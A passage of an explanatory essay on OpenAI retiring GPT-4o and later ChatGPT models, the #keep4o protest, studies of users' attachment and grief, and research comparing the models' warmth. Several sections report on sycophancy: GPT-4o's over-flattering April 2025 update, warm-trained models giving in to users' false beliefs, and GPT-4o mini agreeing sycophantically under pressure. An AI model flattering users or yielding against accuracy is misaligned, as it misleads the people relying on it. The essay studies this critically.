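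OpenAI has not explained why it restored GPT-4o in August but went ahead with retiring it in February, but circumstances had changed. In August it had removed every familiar model overnight, on a day when GPT-5 was malfunctioning, which also angered people who did not care about GPT-4o's warmth. By February most of those users had what they wanted. The users who still objected were easier to refuse, and the lawsuits had made GPT-4o riskier to keep.

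### The adult mode that did not arrive

Meanwhile, in October 2025, Altman had said that ChatGPT would begin to treat adult users like adults and would allow erotica for those who had verified their age. This might have pleased some of the same people. OpenAI, a much larger company than Luka, was proposing to introduce the sexual conversations that Luka had taken away from adults in 2023.

Altman aimed to launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025. OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in early March, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). A spokesperson said the company was prioritizing work that mattered to more users, including improvements to ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. The spokesperson said OpenAI still believed in treating adults like adults, but "getting the experience right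 will take more time" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*).

Later that month OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely. Thubron (2026), in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports that the company wanted to focus on products for businesses. Ryan Beiermeister, then a vice president for product policy, had opposed the plan internally. OpenAI later dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to the adult mode. Investors were also nervous after Elon Musk's company xAI got into serious trouble when people used its chatbot, Grok, to make undressed images of real people, including minors.

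The age checks also had problems. OpenAI had begun to estimate which users were under 18, and some adults complained that ChatGPT had taken them for teenagers. Mistaking children for adults would be worse for an erotic product, since it would let them in. Children's access to Replika had first drawn the Italian regulator's attention.

As of September 2026, the adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The delay caused far less distress than Replika's change in February 2023. People may have been disappointed, but none had spent years with a chatbot companion that suddenly rejected their advances.

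### Later retirements, to December 2026

People who took OpenAI's advice and moved from GPT-4o to one of its newer models soon had to move again. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, the first model it said it had shaped around their feedback, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 26 days after GPT-4o. It removed GPT-4.5 and o3 in the summer, and planned to retire GPT-5.5 on 14 October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*.

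In November OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave on 23 December and stated a general rule. It would usually retire models that were "two generations back", to free computing power for newer ones, TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports. The notice that users received has varied:

| What left ChatGPT | Date of removal | Notice |
|---|---|---|
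| GPT-4o, first time | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second time | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| Standard Voice Mode | 11 December 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 23 December 2026 | About a month |

Since GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI has usually given at least a month's notice before retiring a model. It has not explained why it gave three times as much notice for o3, a reasoning model, as for GPT-4.5.

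Users also protested the retirement of GPT-5.6, but unlike the mourning for GPT-4o, the complaints that TechRadar quotes are mostly about work. One user told OpenAI that its other models were nowhere near as good on "intelligence & nuance" and that they would cancel their Pro subscription. Another said that GPT-5.6 was the only model they could use for cybersecurity research, and a third called it the last great writing model. Some said the change was painful, but the focus on work suggests that users can object to losing a model they don't regard as a partner.

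Users have raised similar objections to losing ChatGPT's voices. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI announced the end of Standard Voice Mode, one of the ways to talk to ChatGPT aloud. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks the company to keep it alongside its newer Live Voice. The campaigners say they depend on it for work, education and accessibility, and they want to preserve the "original character" of all nine voices. Like GPT-4o's supporters, they want the old version to remain an option and do not object to the new one.

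In September 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers back some control over routing by no longer automatically switching them from quick answers to slower reasoning. But ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A year after Turley's announcement, subscribers still cannot make ChatGPT use one model for every conversation.

GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that users at another of Altman's question-and-answer sessions on Reddit complained that the new model had become stupider and asked for GPT-4o again. The campaigner who asked OpenAI that month to release GPT-4o's weights objected that the company was retiring the model as outdated but considered it too valuable ever to release. OpenAI could answer that it would be unable to apply a router or safety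 updates to copies run from published weights, though many of the people asking for the weights would want them for that reason.

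## Who protested against losing GPT-4o, and what they said they had lost

Most of what researchers know about the campaign for GPT-4o comes from posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed the model and then restored it for paying users. Wu collected posts from August 2025 to the end of March 2026, six weeks after the model's final retirement.

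### How many people posted

Lai searched X for every public English-language post with the hashtag and found 1,482, from 381 accounts. More than half of these accounts posted only once. The busiest posted 79 times, and the ten busiest together wrote 416 posts, 28 per cent of the total. Of the 598 replies in the sample, 231 went to Altman and 60 to OpenAI.

Lai reports shares of posts, not of people, and a few frequent posters can shift those shares substantially. For example, she counts 402 posts that expressed attachment to GPT-4o, but this doesn't show how many protesters were attached to the model. The ten busiest accounts together posted enough to have written all 402, though they almost certainly didn't.

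Wu counted posts in every language, excluding replies and reposts, and found 61,846 from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account on average. The campaign was busiest around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, not when OpenAI first removed the model.

Comparing Lai's and Wu's samples with the people who kept selecting GPT-4o once it was optional is fairer than comparing them with all ChatGPT users, most of whom had never chosen it. OpenAI put the first group at 0.1 per cent of users in January 2026. If that came to 500,000 people, Wu's accounts would equal about one in 80 of them. ChatGPT as a whole had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, or 1.8 million for every account in Lai's sample and about 112,000 for every account in Wu's.

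Posts tagged #keep4o can't show how common the campaign's view was, however many a researcher collects, because people who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts also miss many people who wanted the model back. Some don't use X, some complained on Reddit or cancelled their subscriptions, and some would not tell strangers that they were grieving for a chatbot. More than three times as many people signed the petition to keep GPT-4o as there are accounts in Wu's collection.

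Wu's posts had received 1.9 million likes, about 31 per post, which is a sign of some wider support. But the same few thousand supporters could have liked hundreds of posts each.

The posts are better evidence of the kinds of loss people felt and what they asked OpenAI to do. If hundreds of posts describe a loss, some users certainly felt it. But a loss that hardly anyone mentions could still be common among people who didn't post, particularly if it is embarrassing or dull.

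### A companion, a collaborator or both

Lai and a second coder read all 1,482 posts, marked each for ten possible signs of dependence on the model, and found at least one sign in 611. About 27 per cent of all posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment, and 13 per cent expressed instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on the model as a tool. About 6 per cent expressed both.

Many of the attached users had named their chatbot and did not think it could survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another regretted having had no chance to say goodbye to a chatbot called Hugh. Unlike Soulmate's users, few GPT-4o supporters wrote about recreating their companions on other services. Lai suggests that they saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so their only remedy was to make OpenAI change its mind. This may be true of the people who posted,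 but anyone who had happily moved to another chatbot would have had less reason to join the campaign.

Other users described GPT-4o as a working partner. One person who ran a creative business said losing it without notice was a huge blow. These users had learned the model's quirks and written prompts to suit it, and they found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable. Some also disliked GPT-5's manner, and one did not care whether it was smarter, because "a lot of smart people are assholes".

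The 13 per cent figure for instrumental dependency probably overstates how many posts were about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7 per cent, are coded for productivity, and one for relying on the model to make decisions. At least 136 of the 192 posts in this group must therefore have qualified under another code, most likely "personal relevance". That code covers users who felt respected, remembered and understood, which has more to do with attachment than with work.

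Lai's figure for attachment may be too low. The relationships category in her codebook includes a code for treating the model as more than a tool, and 489 posts have that code. Yet she counts only 402 posts as relational, so she must have left out some of the 489. Including them all would raise the share of relational posts from 27 per cent to at least 33.

But the codebook was likely to capture more attachment to GPT-4o than reliance on it for work. Most of its ten codes concern companionship, loneliness or feeling understood, and only two concern getting tasks done. A post complaining that GPT-5 was worse at programming might have received none of these codes, and 871 posts received none. The sample supports the conclusion that attachment was a major theme of the August protest, but it can't show how much larger a theme it was than disruption to people's work.

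Wu examined the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes to it. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 included a reason. GPT-4o mini sorted these posts by reason, assigning up to two reasons to each.

Wu is an independent researcher and has so far published only a preliminary check of this sorting. Five language models and one person who had not helped write the categories classified the same 200 posts. The last column of the table shows how well the person agreed with the majority of the models, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect.

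| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | Agreement between person and models |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and the relationship | 37% | 0.62 |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% | 0.58 |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | 0.59 |
| No adequate replacement | 28% | 0.80 |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% | 0.73 |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | 0.52 |

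Agreement was moderate for most categories and good for only two. The second, third and fourth most common reasons are within three percentage points of one another, so a different coder could easily change their order. A safer conclusion is that the relationship was probably the most common reason, and that people gave several others about equally often.

Lai's 27 per cent is a share of all posts and Wu's 37 per cent is not, so the two figures are not comparable. Trust and the relationship account for only 15 per cent of all the posts that Wu classified. This lower figure does not show that attachment faded after August 2025, because Wu counted attachment only when people used it as an argument for keeping the model. A post that only mourned GPT-4o would not have been counted.

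In Wu's results, companionship and collaboration also often go together. The personal support category covers help with work, study, creative projects and everyday decisions, along with habits built up over months of use. In 63 per cent of the posts in this category, people also cited trust or the relationship. The person and the models agreed least on this category, however, so the exact percentage is doubtful.

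### From losing a choice to claiming a right

Lai argues that the protest became collective because OpenAI had taken away users' choice, which turned private grievances into a demand for rights. She draws on the psychological theory of reactance, according to which people try to regain a freedom they feel someone has openly restricted. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls a plate away from a child.

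To test the idea, Lai used lists of words and phrases. One list graded how strongly a post complained of lost choice, from no complaint at all to coercive terms such as "forced" or "yanked away". Two others picked out posts that claimed rights, with words like "consent" and "democracy", and posts that expressed grief or betrayal, with words like "soul" and "goodbye". The results were:

| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Claimed a right | Expressed grief or betrayal |
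|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit, such as "can't choose" | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive, such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai's argument depends heavily on the last row, where 16 of the 31 posts claimed a right. If 31 different people had written them, chance would be unlikely to explain such a large difference. But ten accounts wrote more than a quarter of the whole sample, so a few people may have written several of these posts. Lai calls the pattern suggestive, not definitive.

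The middle row is a problem for her theory. People who wrote that they had no option or could not choose were explicitly complaining about lost choice, yet they claimed rights no more often than everyone else. Lai interprets this to mean that rights claims become common only once people feel coerced. The difference could also come from angry people using stronger language of every kind.

Some of the association may come from the word lists. Lai says she kept them separate so that the same words would not count twice, but she gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive wording and "consent" as an example of a rights claim. Even if the lists did not overlap, someone who writes "you forced this on us, and we have a right to choose" is making one complaint in two ways. The two kinds of wording will therefore tend to appear together whether or not one caused the other.

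Lai also concludes that complaints about choice were linked to rights claims but not to grief. She combined the explicit and coercive posts and compared them with the rest. The combined posts were 2.05 times as likely to claim a right (95 per cent confidence interval 1.42 to 2.97) and 1.12 times as likely to express grief or betrayal (0.64 to 1.96). These intervals overlap, and a true ratio of 1.7 in both cases would be consistent with both results. The evidence is stronger for a link with rights claims than for one with grief, but it does not establish that the two links differ.

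The word list also found only about a tenth of the posts in which two coders, who graded every post by hand, saw some loss of choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the coders saw it in roughly 670 posts, or 45 per cent of the sample, while the word list found it in 83. The hundreds of missed posts ended up in the comparison group, which would normally make a real difference look smaller. Comparing posts by the coders' grades would test Lai's theory better.

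The 45 per cent figure matters more than the result from the 31 posts. It includes milder complaints, such as complaints that the model had changed suddenly, but it suggests that more posts objected to how OpenAI made the change than expressed attachment to GPT-4o. It does not show that the objection turned grief into protest, because Lai did not track whether the same people posted first about grief and later in protest. People may also have picked up the language of rights from the campaign after joining it.

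Wu's larger collection gives some support to the separation Lai describes. Among posts demanding more control over which model people could use, half cited users' rights as a reason and only 11 per cent cited the relationship. Among posts demanding that OpenAI explain or answer for its decisions, 38 per cent cited users' rights and 9 per cent the relationship. Among posts objecting to users being portrayed as addicted or deluded, more cited the relationship (38 per cent) than users' rights (16 per cent). Wu has not yet checked how reliably the model classified these demands.

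Of the posts Wu studied, 27,560 made demands, many of which went beyond bringing back GPT-4o. About 46 per cent of these posts called for OpenAI to account for its actions, and 42 per cent asked it to restore or keep the model. A fifth objected to routing, safety filters or other changes to how the model behaved. Fewer than 4 per cent asked for long-term preservation or a copy that users could run themselves, and only about 1 per cent asked for compensation.

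Having a choice may also affect how much people grieve, even when they do not mention it. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, participants mourned less when they had the option to go back. That is better evidence of the effect of choice than the wording of Lai's posts.

### Japanese and English reactions

Lai studied only posts in English. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, over 90% of them from X. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" and "gpt4o", so the sample could include people who had not joined the campaign. Naito counted a post as showing attachment if it described the model as something like a person, such as a trusted partner, or expressed an emotional response to its personality.

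By this standard, 58 of the Japanese posts (78 per cent) showed attachment, compared with 29 of the English ones (38 per cent). The English posts included more insults, more criticism of OpenAI as a company and many more jokes and memes that did not fit any category. Only six of the 150 posts mainly compared the two models' performance.

Naito sorted the posts together with GPT-5, the model many of the posts complained about, and made the final decision on the 27 posts where their classifications differed. Naito reports an agreement score of 0.82 after correcting for chance, but 123 matches out of 150 is 82 per cent before any correction, so the corrected score should be lower.

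It matters more that Naito put ambiguous posts in the category with the stronger emotional tone. Such posts were more common in Japanese, so this would raise the Japanese figure. The share of Japanese posts showing attachment would fall to 42 per cent if all 27 disputed posts were Japanese and misclassified, and the difference between the languages would nearly disappear. But many of the disputed posts were sarcastic ones in English. If 13 were Japanese and misclassified, the share would still be 61 per cent, so the coding alone probably does not explain the difference.

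It is unclear what explains the difference between the Japanese and English posts. Naito cites the idea that people in Japan tend to understand themselves through their relationships, while people in Western countries tend to see themselves as more independent, but did not measure this in anyone who posted. People who discuss AI on X in Japanese may also differ from those who do so in English in age, occupation or use of ChatGPT, and English-language posts come from many countries. People often joke about bad news online, which could also hide some attachment in the English posts.

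The sample is also too small and covers too short a period to establish a general difference between the two groups of users. Wu's collection includes 38 languages and covers eight months, so it could support a much better comparison. The English figure still suggests that attachment was common among people who posted about GPT-4o in the first two days, whether or not they used the campaign's hashtag.

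### Before and after on Reddit and other platforms

None of these three studies can show how people's mood changed, because a campaign's hashtag has no posts from before the campaign. Reddit communities have earlier posts, and people who like an update can post there too. The 2026 version of the Replika study also uses Reddit posts about the launch of GPT-5. Ru cites it and the study by Do and colleagues as evidence that major updates can lead to more negative posts, talk of loss and a wish to have the old version back.

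The Replika case helps interpret the reaction to GPT-5 because it shows that people can react similarly to a companion app and a general assistant. But GPT-5's launch is a less clear test of attachment, since an increase in negative posts that week could reflect grief, the broken router or the loss of o3.

Do and colleagues examined 30 disruptions on 19 platforms, so their results depend less on the circumstances of one launch. They put GPT-4o's removal in the same category as the closure of Soulmate, even though ChatGPT was still running, because in both cases users lost what they had been talking to. They treated the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering as a less serious disruption, since the model stayed available and only its manner changed.

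For 19 of the 30 disruptions, the team could find an exact date and a busy enough Reddit community. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments made in 44 communities between 90 days before each disruption and 14 days after it. Software estimated how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal feelings, and measured the emotional tone and intensity of language associated with grief. The control communities were about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

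At the start of an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10 per cent, those of suicidal expression by 11.5 per cent and those of stress by 6 per cent. These are relative changes, so if 2 per cent of posts in a community had expressed suicidal feeling beforehand, an 11.5 per cent increase in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2 per cent. The estimates are uncertain, and the interval for suicidal expression runs from a fall of 1 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent. The team found no clear average increase in depression or loneliness.

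Individual disruptions differed widely from the average. When a company removed or severely limited something that sustained the relationship, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the immediate change in the odds of suicidal expression was 46 per cent higher than in other disruptions. When a company gave users no practical help with the disruption, the change in the odds of loneliness was 49 per cent higher. Both estimates are imprecise because there were only 19 disruptions to compare. The plausible range is about 10 to 91 per cent for suicidal expression and 7 to 108 per cent for loneliness.

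After the disruptions that took away the most, language associated with grief became more intense but also more positive in tone, which does not fit a simple account of harm. People may have been sharing fond memories or saying affectionate goodbyes, as some Replika users did in February 2023. When someone writes that OpenAI "killed" their friend, the software can't distinguish danger from forceful protest. These results describe what communities wrote and do not measure anyone's mental health.

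After the initial rise, the odds of stress fell by about 0.4 per cent a day, although this estimate is uncertain too. At that rate, the increase would disappear in about two weeks, which is also when the team stopped counting. In Wu's collection, some of GPT-4o's supporters were still posting in March 2026, seven months after they first lost the model.

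## Whether the newer models were colder

Many people who wanted GPT-4o back said its successors were cold or had lost its empathy. If so, the difference should show when the old and new models answer the same messages. Researchers have compared them in several ways since August 2025, and the results conflict.

### A clinical test of empathy

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, expected GPT-4o to be more empathetic than the newer models. They tested this with 14 conversations scripted by a clinical psychologist, eight about mental health and six in the style of companion chats. In one, a lonely retiree comes to depend on the chatbot. In another, a 17-year-old talks about self-harm. Each script had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied.

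The researchers ran every script five times on GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, a small reasoning model that they had included by mistake and decided to keep. Another language model then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including these three:

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
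| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in crisis detection and advice safety were statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger. In the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 for crisis detection in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. When the user described panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for advice safety and GPT-4o scored 9.68.

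Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally showed unusual understanding, and people remembered those moments. They also suggest that users may have felt cared for when GPT-4o told them to see a doctor. No users took part in the study, so both ideas are untested. The first also fits the results poorly, because GPT-4o was inconsistent mostly in detecting crises. Its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and less than those of o4-mini, which had no campaign to keep it.

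The study makes a large fall in the empathy score unlikely. If the 70 conversations with each model count as independent, the results are compatible with anything from GPT-4o scoring about 0.1 higher to GPT-5-mini scoring about 0.3 higher. It is much less certain that this score captures what users missed.

The researchers' system prompt told all three models to "be warm". They describe the results as default behaviour, but they measured how empathetic each model is when asked to be warm. The users who complained about GPT-5's manner had not asked for anything special. The scores were also close to the maximum, with a median of 9 for empathy on every model, which leaves little room to distinguish a kind reply from a memorable one.

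The scoring software belongs to the first author's company, and the researchers had not yet checked its scores against those of human experts. A language model can be a poor substitute for human readers on this sort of question. In the 2026 study *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, people who compared 20 pairs of texts preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o for empathy about 69 per cent of the time. They differed widely, with one person preferring GPT-4o on four of the six qualities and another preferring GPT-5 on all six. The language model acting as judge chose GPT-5 at least 90 per cent of the time on every quality.

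Keeman and Keeman also tested different models from the ones users were arguing about. They used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 through the API, and ChatGPT's version had changed several times since then. GPT-5-mini is a smaller relative of the model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The user in the test was a script, and none of the models had any memories of it.

### Friendliness, length and layout

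*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring AI personality, compares the chat versions of several GPT-5 models with GPT-4o. In the table, GPT-4o is always 0, and a positive number means the newer model showed more of the trait.

| Trait | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier tone | +0.26 | −0.18 | +0.14 |
| More enthusiastic tone | +0.11 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| Engages more actively with the user | +0.53 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
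| Longer replies | +0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| More bold and italic text | +0.69 | −0.50 | −0.43 |

By this measure, GPT-5 was friendlier than GPT-4o, the opposite of what the protesters said. GPT-5.1 was less friendly than GPT-4o, although OpenAI said that people who missed the older model had helped shape it.

The differences in length and layout were mostly larger than those in friendliness, and they could affect how warm a reply seems. Someone used to three chatty paragraphs may find two sentences curt, even if both express the same sympathy. A long answer full of bold headings can also seem cold, because friends don't usually write to each other that way.

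An earlier study, *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025), claimed to confirm users' impressions objectively. It sent test messages to nine models through the API and gave GPT-5 a warmth score of zero. But GPT-5's replies averaged only eight characters. The test probably received blank or cut-off replies, so the zero isn't evidence of how warm GPT-5 was. The other scores don't support the protesters either, since GPT-4o scored as less warm than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

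### Choosing without knowing which model wrote the reply

People's choices are better evidence than automatic scores if they don't know which model they are reading. The most careful comparison of this kind comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers and paid for the study itself. Its 490 paid evaluators wrote their own messages, on subjects such as personal advice, casual chat and complaints, and compared unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations. Surge used the versions that OpenAI labelled as its latest ChatGPT models, which makes this a fairer test of the August 2025 change than Keeman and Keeman's.

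Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48 per cent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 per cent, with the rest tied. If people had no overall preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight, so Surge's description of the result as "a clear preference" is too strong.

Evaluators found GPT-4o more casual and natural than GPT-5, and sometimes more emotionally intelligent. One said GPT-4o was like a friend who had sensed how they felt, while GPT-5 gave useful advice but missed the "vulnerability and yearning" in their message. When someone wanted to vent, GPT-5 could also reply with a bulleted list of solutions. Keeman and Keeman found a similar readiness to advise in GPT-5-mini, and it could seem cold even in a polite reply. GPT-4o had the same fault to a lesser degree, and evaluators said that more than half of both models' replies sounded robotic.

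Some evaluators preferred GPT-5 for its restraint. When one wrote about feeling shy at the gym, GPT-4o replied that just thinking about the problem made them brave, which the evaluator found unnecessary. Evaluators noticed some sycophancy in 9 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 2 per cent of GPT-5's. OpenAI's own tests also found GPT-5 less sycophantic, but the evaluators noticed no sycophancy in most of GPT-4o's answers. Others liked GPT-5's follow-up questions, which made it seem more interested in continuing the conversation, though the questions were often formulaic.

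An anonymous developer set up a less formal test in August 2025, a website where anyone could vote on pairs of answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. There was no official count, and people may have been more likely to post a result that surprised them. The developer had told both models to write short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart.

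That instruction made the models harder to identify but removed much of what users said they liked. GPT-4o did slightly better in Surge's test, which allowed emojis and long answers, and slightly worse on the website, which did not. This is consistent with its appeal lying partly in style, although the two tests had different voters and both results were close. Surge's evaluators may also have recognised GPT-4o by its emojis, so their test was probably not completely blind.

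GPT-5 also did poorly in a broader comparison. Scale AI, another data company, asks people to vote between answers from different chatbots during their normal chats. GPT-5 often lost, and voters ranked it lower when it spent more effort on reasoning. The votes did not compare it directly with GPT-4o, but they suggest that its problems extended beyond people attached to the older model.

None of these tests can show what it is like to use a model for months. Jokes that are charming at first may become tiresome, and Kirk and colleagues found that over four weeks, friendly chatbots lost much of their early lead. Other qualities may become more valuable with time, such as the ability to comfort a particular person in the way they like. Counting votes also gives someone with a mild preference the same weight as someone who would grieve the loss of a model, so a model could lose narrowly among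 people new to it and still be irreplaceable to a few of its regular users.

### Whether warmth brings sycophancy with it

OpenAI said it wanted GPT-5 to be less sycophantic without being less kind. That may be difficult if the two traits are closely connected. Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warmer made more mistakes, which suggests a connection. One of the five models they studied was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

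Error rates rose most on medical questions (8.6 percentage points) and common misconceptions (8.4), and less on conspiracy theories (5.4) and trivia (4.9). Relative to the original error rates, the average rise was about 60 per cent. Warm models also wrote shorter replies, but that explained little of the difference. The published paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average in the main analysis.

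The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks whether the Moon landings were real. The original model answers yes, while the warm one answers that people have differing opinions. Yet most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A company that relied on those tests could easily miss the problem. Merely using a system prompt to tell models to be warm sometimes had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

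Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They took 15,870 conversations from the public collection Ibrahim and colleagues had used, and trained one version of each of three smaller models on warm rewrites of the replies and another on the original replies. The second version often became at least as unreliable as the first. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, both kinds of training reduced one Llama model's accuracy from 74 to 65 per cent. Shi and colleagues blame the training data, which consisted of long chats that had little in common with the test questions.

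Ibrahim and colleagues had checked for this by training three models on curt rewrites, and the training did little harm. Both results could be right, because those three models were much larger than at least two of the models Shi and colleagues used, and were trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Small models may lose knowledge more easily during further training. The original replies also came from earlier versions of ChatGPT, so a newer model could have learned their mistakes.

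Shi and colleagues' next experiment suggests that warmth still matters. They made two versions of a smaller training set that was closer to the test questions. Every reply in the first was warm. In the second, the tone suited the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. After training on the warm version, all three models did worse on a test of whether their answers stay the same under pressure. The Llama model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. With varied tones, it fell only to 0.42, and another model's score rose.

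Neither adjusting the tone nor careful prompting solved the problem of sycophancy, however. With the adjusted tone, the Llama model resisted the user's opinion on a multiple-choice test 9.6 per cent of the time, up from 3.7 per cent. GPT-4o mini gave a sycophantic answer 89 per cent of the time even with the best of eight system prompts.

Part of the difficulty is that some tests of sycophancy count sympathy as a fault. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy and sympathy separately. In one example, a user's friends have humiliated them for believing that the Earth is flat. A good reply would say clearly that the Earth is round and also acknowledge that being humiliated hurts. The researchers tested eight widely used models in 500 simulated conversations in which the user kept pressing for agreement. The models tended to give in, but when instructed to put accuracy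 first, they tended to become cold and dismissive.

The researchers chose many of these conversations because another model had already handled them badly, so failures are probably rarer in ordinary use. A language model did the scoring here as well. But the result suggests that a company that tests only for sycophancy after an episode like April 2025 could easily mistake a model that ignores people's feelings for an improvement.

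Some evidence suggests that a model can be warm without being flattering. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training that made models both safer and warmer than the originals, though they scored slightly lower on a general-knowledge test. However, safety there did not mean avoiding flattery, and warmth was scored only from the models' wording. Nobody has yet shown that a model can, over months of conversation, keep the manner people liked in GPT-4o and still disagree with them when it should.

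### What users probably lost

A general loss of empathy is the least likely explanation for the protest, because neither the clinical scores nor the friendliness ratings show one when GPT-5 models replaced GPT-4o. Users may still have been right about their own conversations. Many of them probably used "empathy" to mean that a reply made them feel understood, and Surge's evaluators, who didn't know which model they were reading, sometimes felt this more with GPT-4o.

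OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive, and the evaluators noticed its more professional tone. This was a real loss for some people, particularly those who wanted company more than advice. But strangers were split almost evenly between the two styles, so style alone is unlikely to have made people grieve.

Familiarity probably accounts for much of the rest. People had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded and how to get what they wanted from it. Any replacement, even a warmer one, would have disrupted that. A better experiment would recruit people who had used one model for months, keep their saved memories, and switch some of them to another model without telling them which group they were in. If those who stayed with the old model also began to find it cold, expectation would explain part of the complaint. If only those who were switched noticed a difference, researchers could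 test whether matching the old model's tone removed that difference.

Users who had named their chatbots probably felt they had lost a particular relationship. It included their companion's manner, their past conversations, and their belief that the same companion would answer the next message. A test that uses only new conversations, with no shared history, cannot measure this loss. Two models could score as equally kind, and someone who had talked to one of them every night for a year could still be right that the other was not the same.

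## What the protests do and do not show about the character people want

In April 2025 ChatGPT users protested because GPT-4o praised them too much, and in August many protested because GPT-5 was too cool towards them. It is more likely that different people were complaining each time than that users changed their minds in under four months. Neither group probably represented the hundreds of millions who used ChatGPT every week and posted nothing.

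The grief over GPT-4o and the old Replika has different implications for a chatbot's character depending on its cause. It would count in favour of warmth if people lost something that was doing them good, but against it if they had become dependent on a product that encouraged dependence. If they minded losing a choice, or disliked change as users of most software do, their protest would be weak evidence about warmth.

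### Who protests and who stays quiet

People choose a product partly for its character. Someone who wanted brisk answers and no affection would not have kept using Replika for three years, so by February 2023 most of its long-standing users were people who liked the old manner. In a fair poll, most of them would have favoured that manner, even if most people who did not use the app would have hated it. ChatGPT's users are more mixed because they use it for many purposes. But once GPT-4o became optional, liking it was the main reason to select it, so a poll of the people who selected it would be just as skewed.

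Users with the most at stake are also the most likely to speak up. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when dissatisfied customers leave, and voice, when they stay and complain. Research on other platforms has found that users are more likely to protest when leaving is hard. A person who used GPT-4o for recipes could quickly try a rival chatbot, but a person who believed their companion existed only inside GPT-4o could not move it to another one.

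People also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, an idea central to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose. In experiments Kahneman later ran with Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had been given a mug minutes earlier typically asked about twice as much to part with it as others would pay for one. The effect may be stronger for a chatbot that someone has named and used for much longer.

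Protests are a poor guide to which character new users would like best, because they favour whichever character came first. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5 first and replaced it with GPT-4o a year later, users might well have campaigned to save GPT-5. Something like this happened in November 2026, when users objected to losing GPT-5.6.

The distress is real even when a person feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain. This bias matters when a company uses the protest to decide what most people want, but much less when it wants to know whether it has hurt someone.

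### A benefit withdrawn

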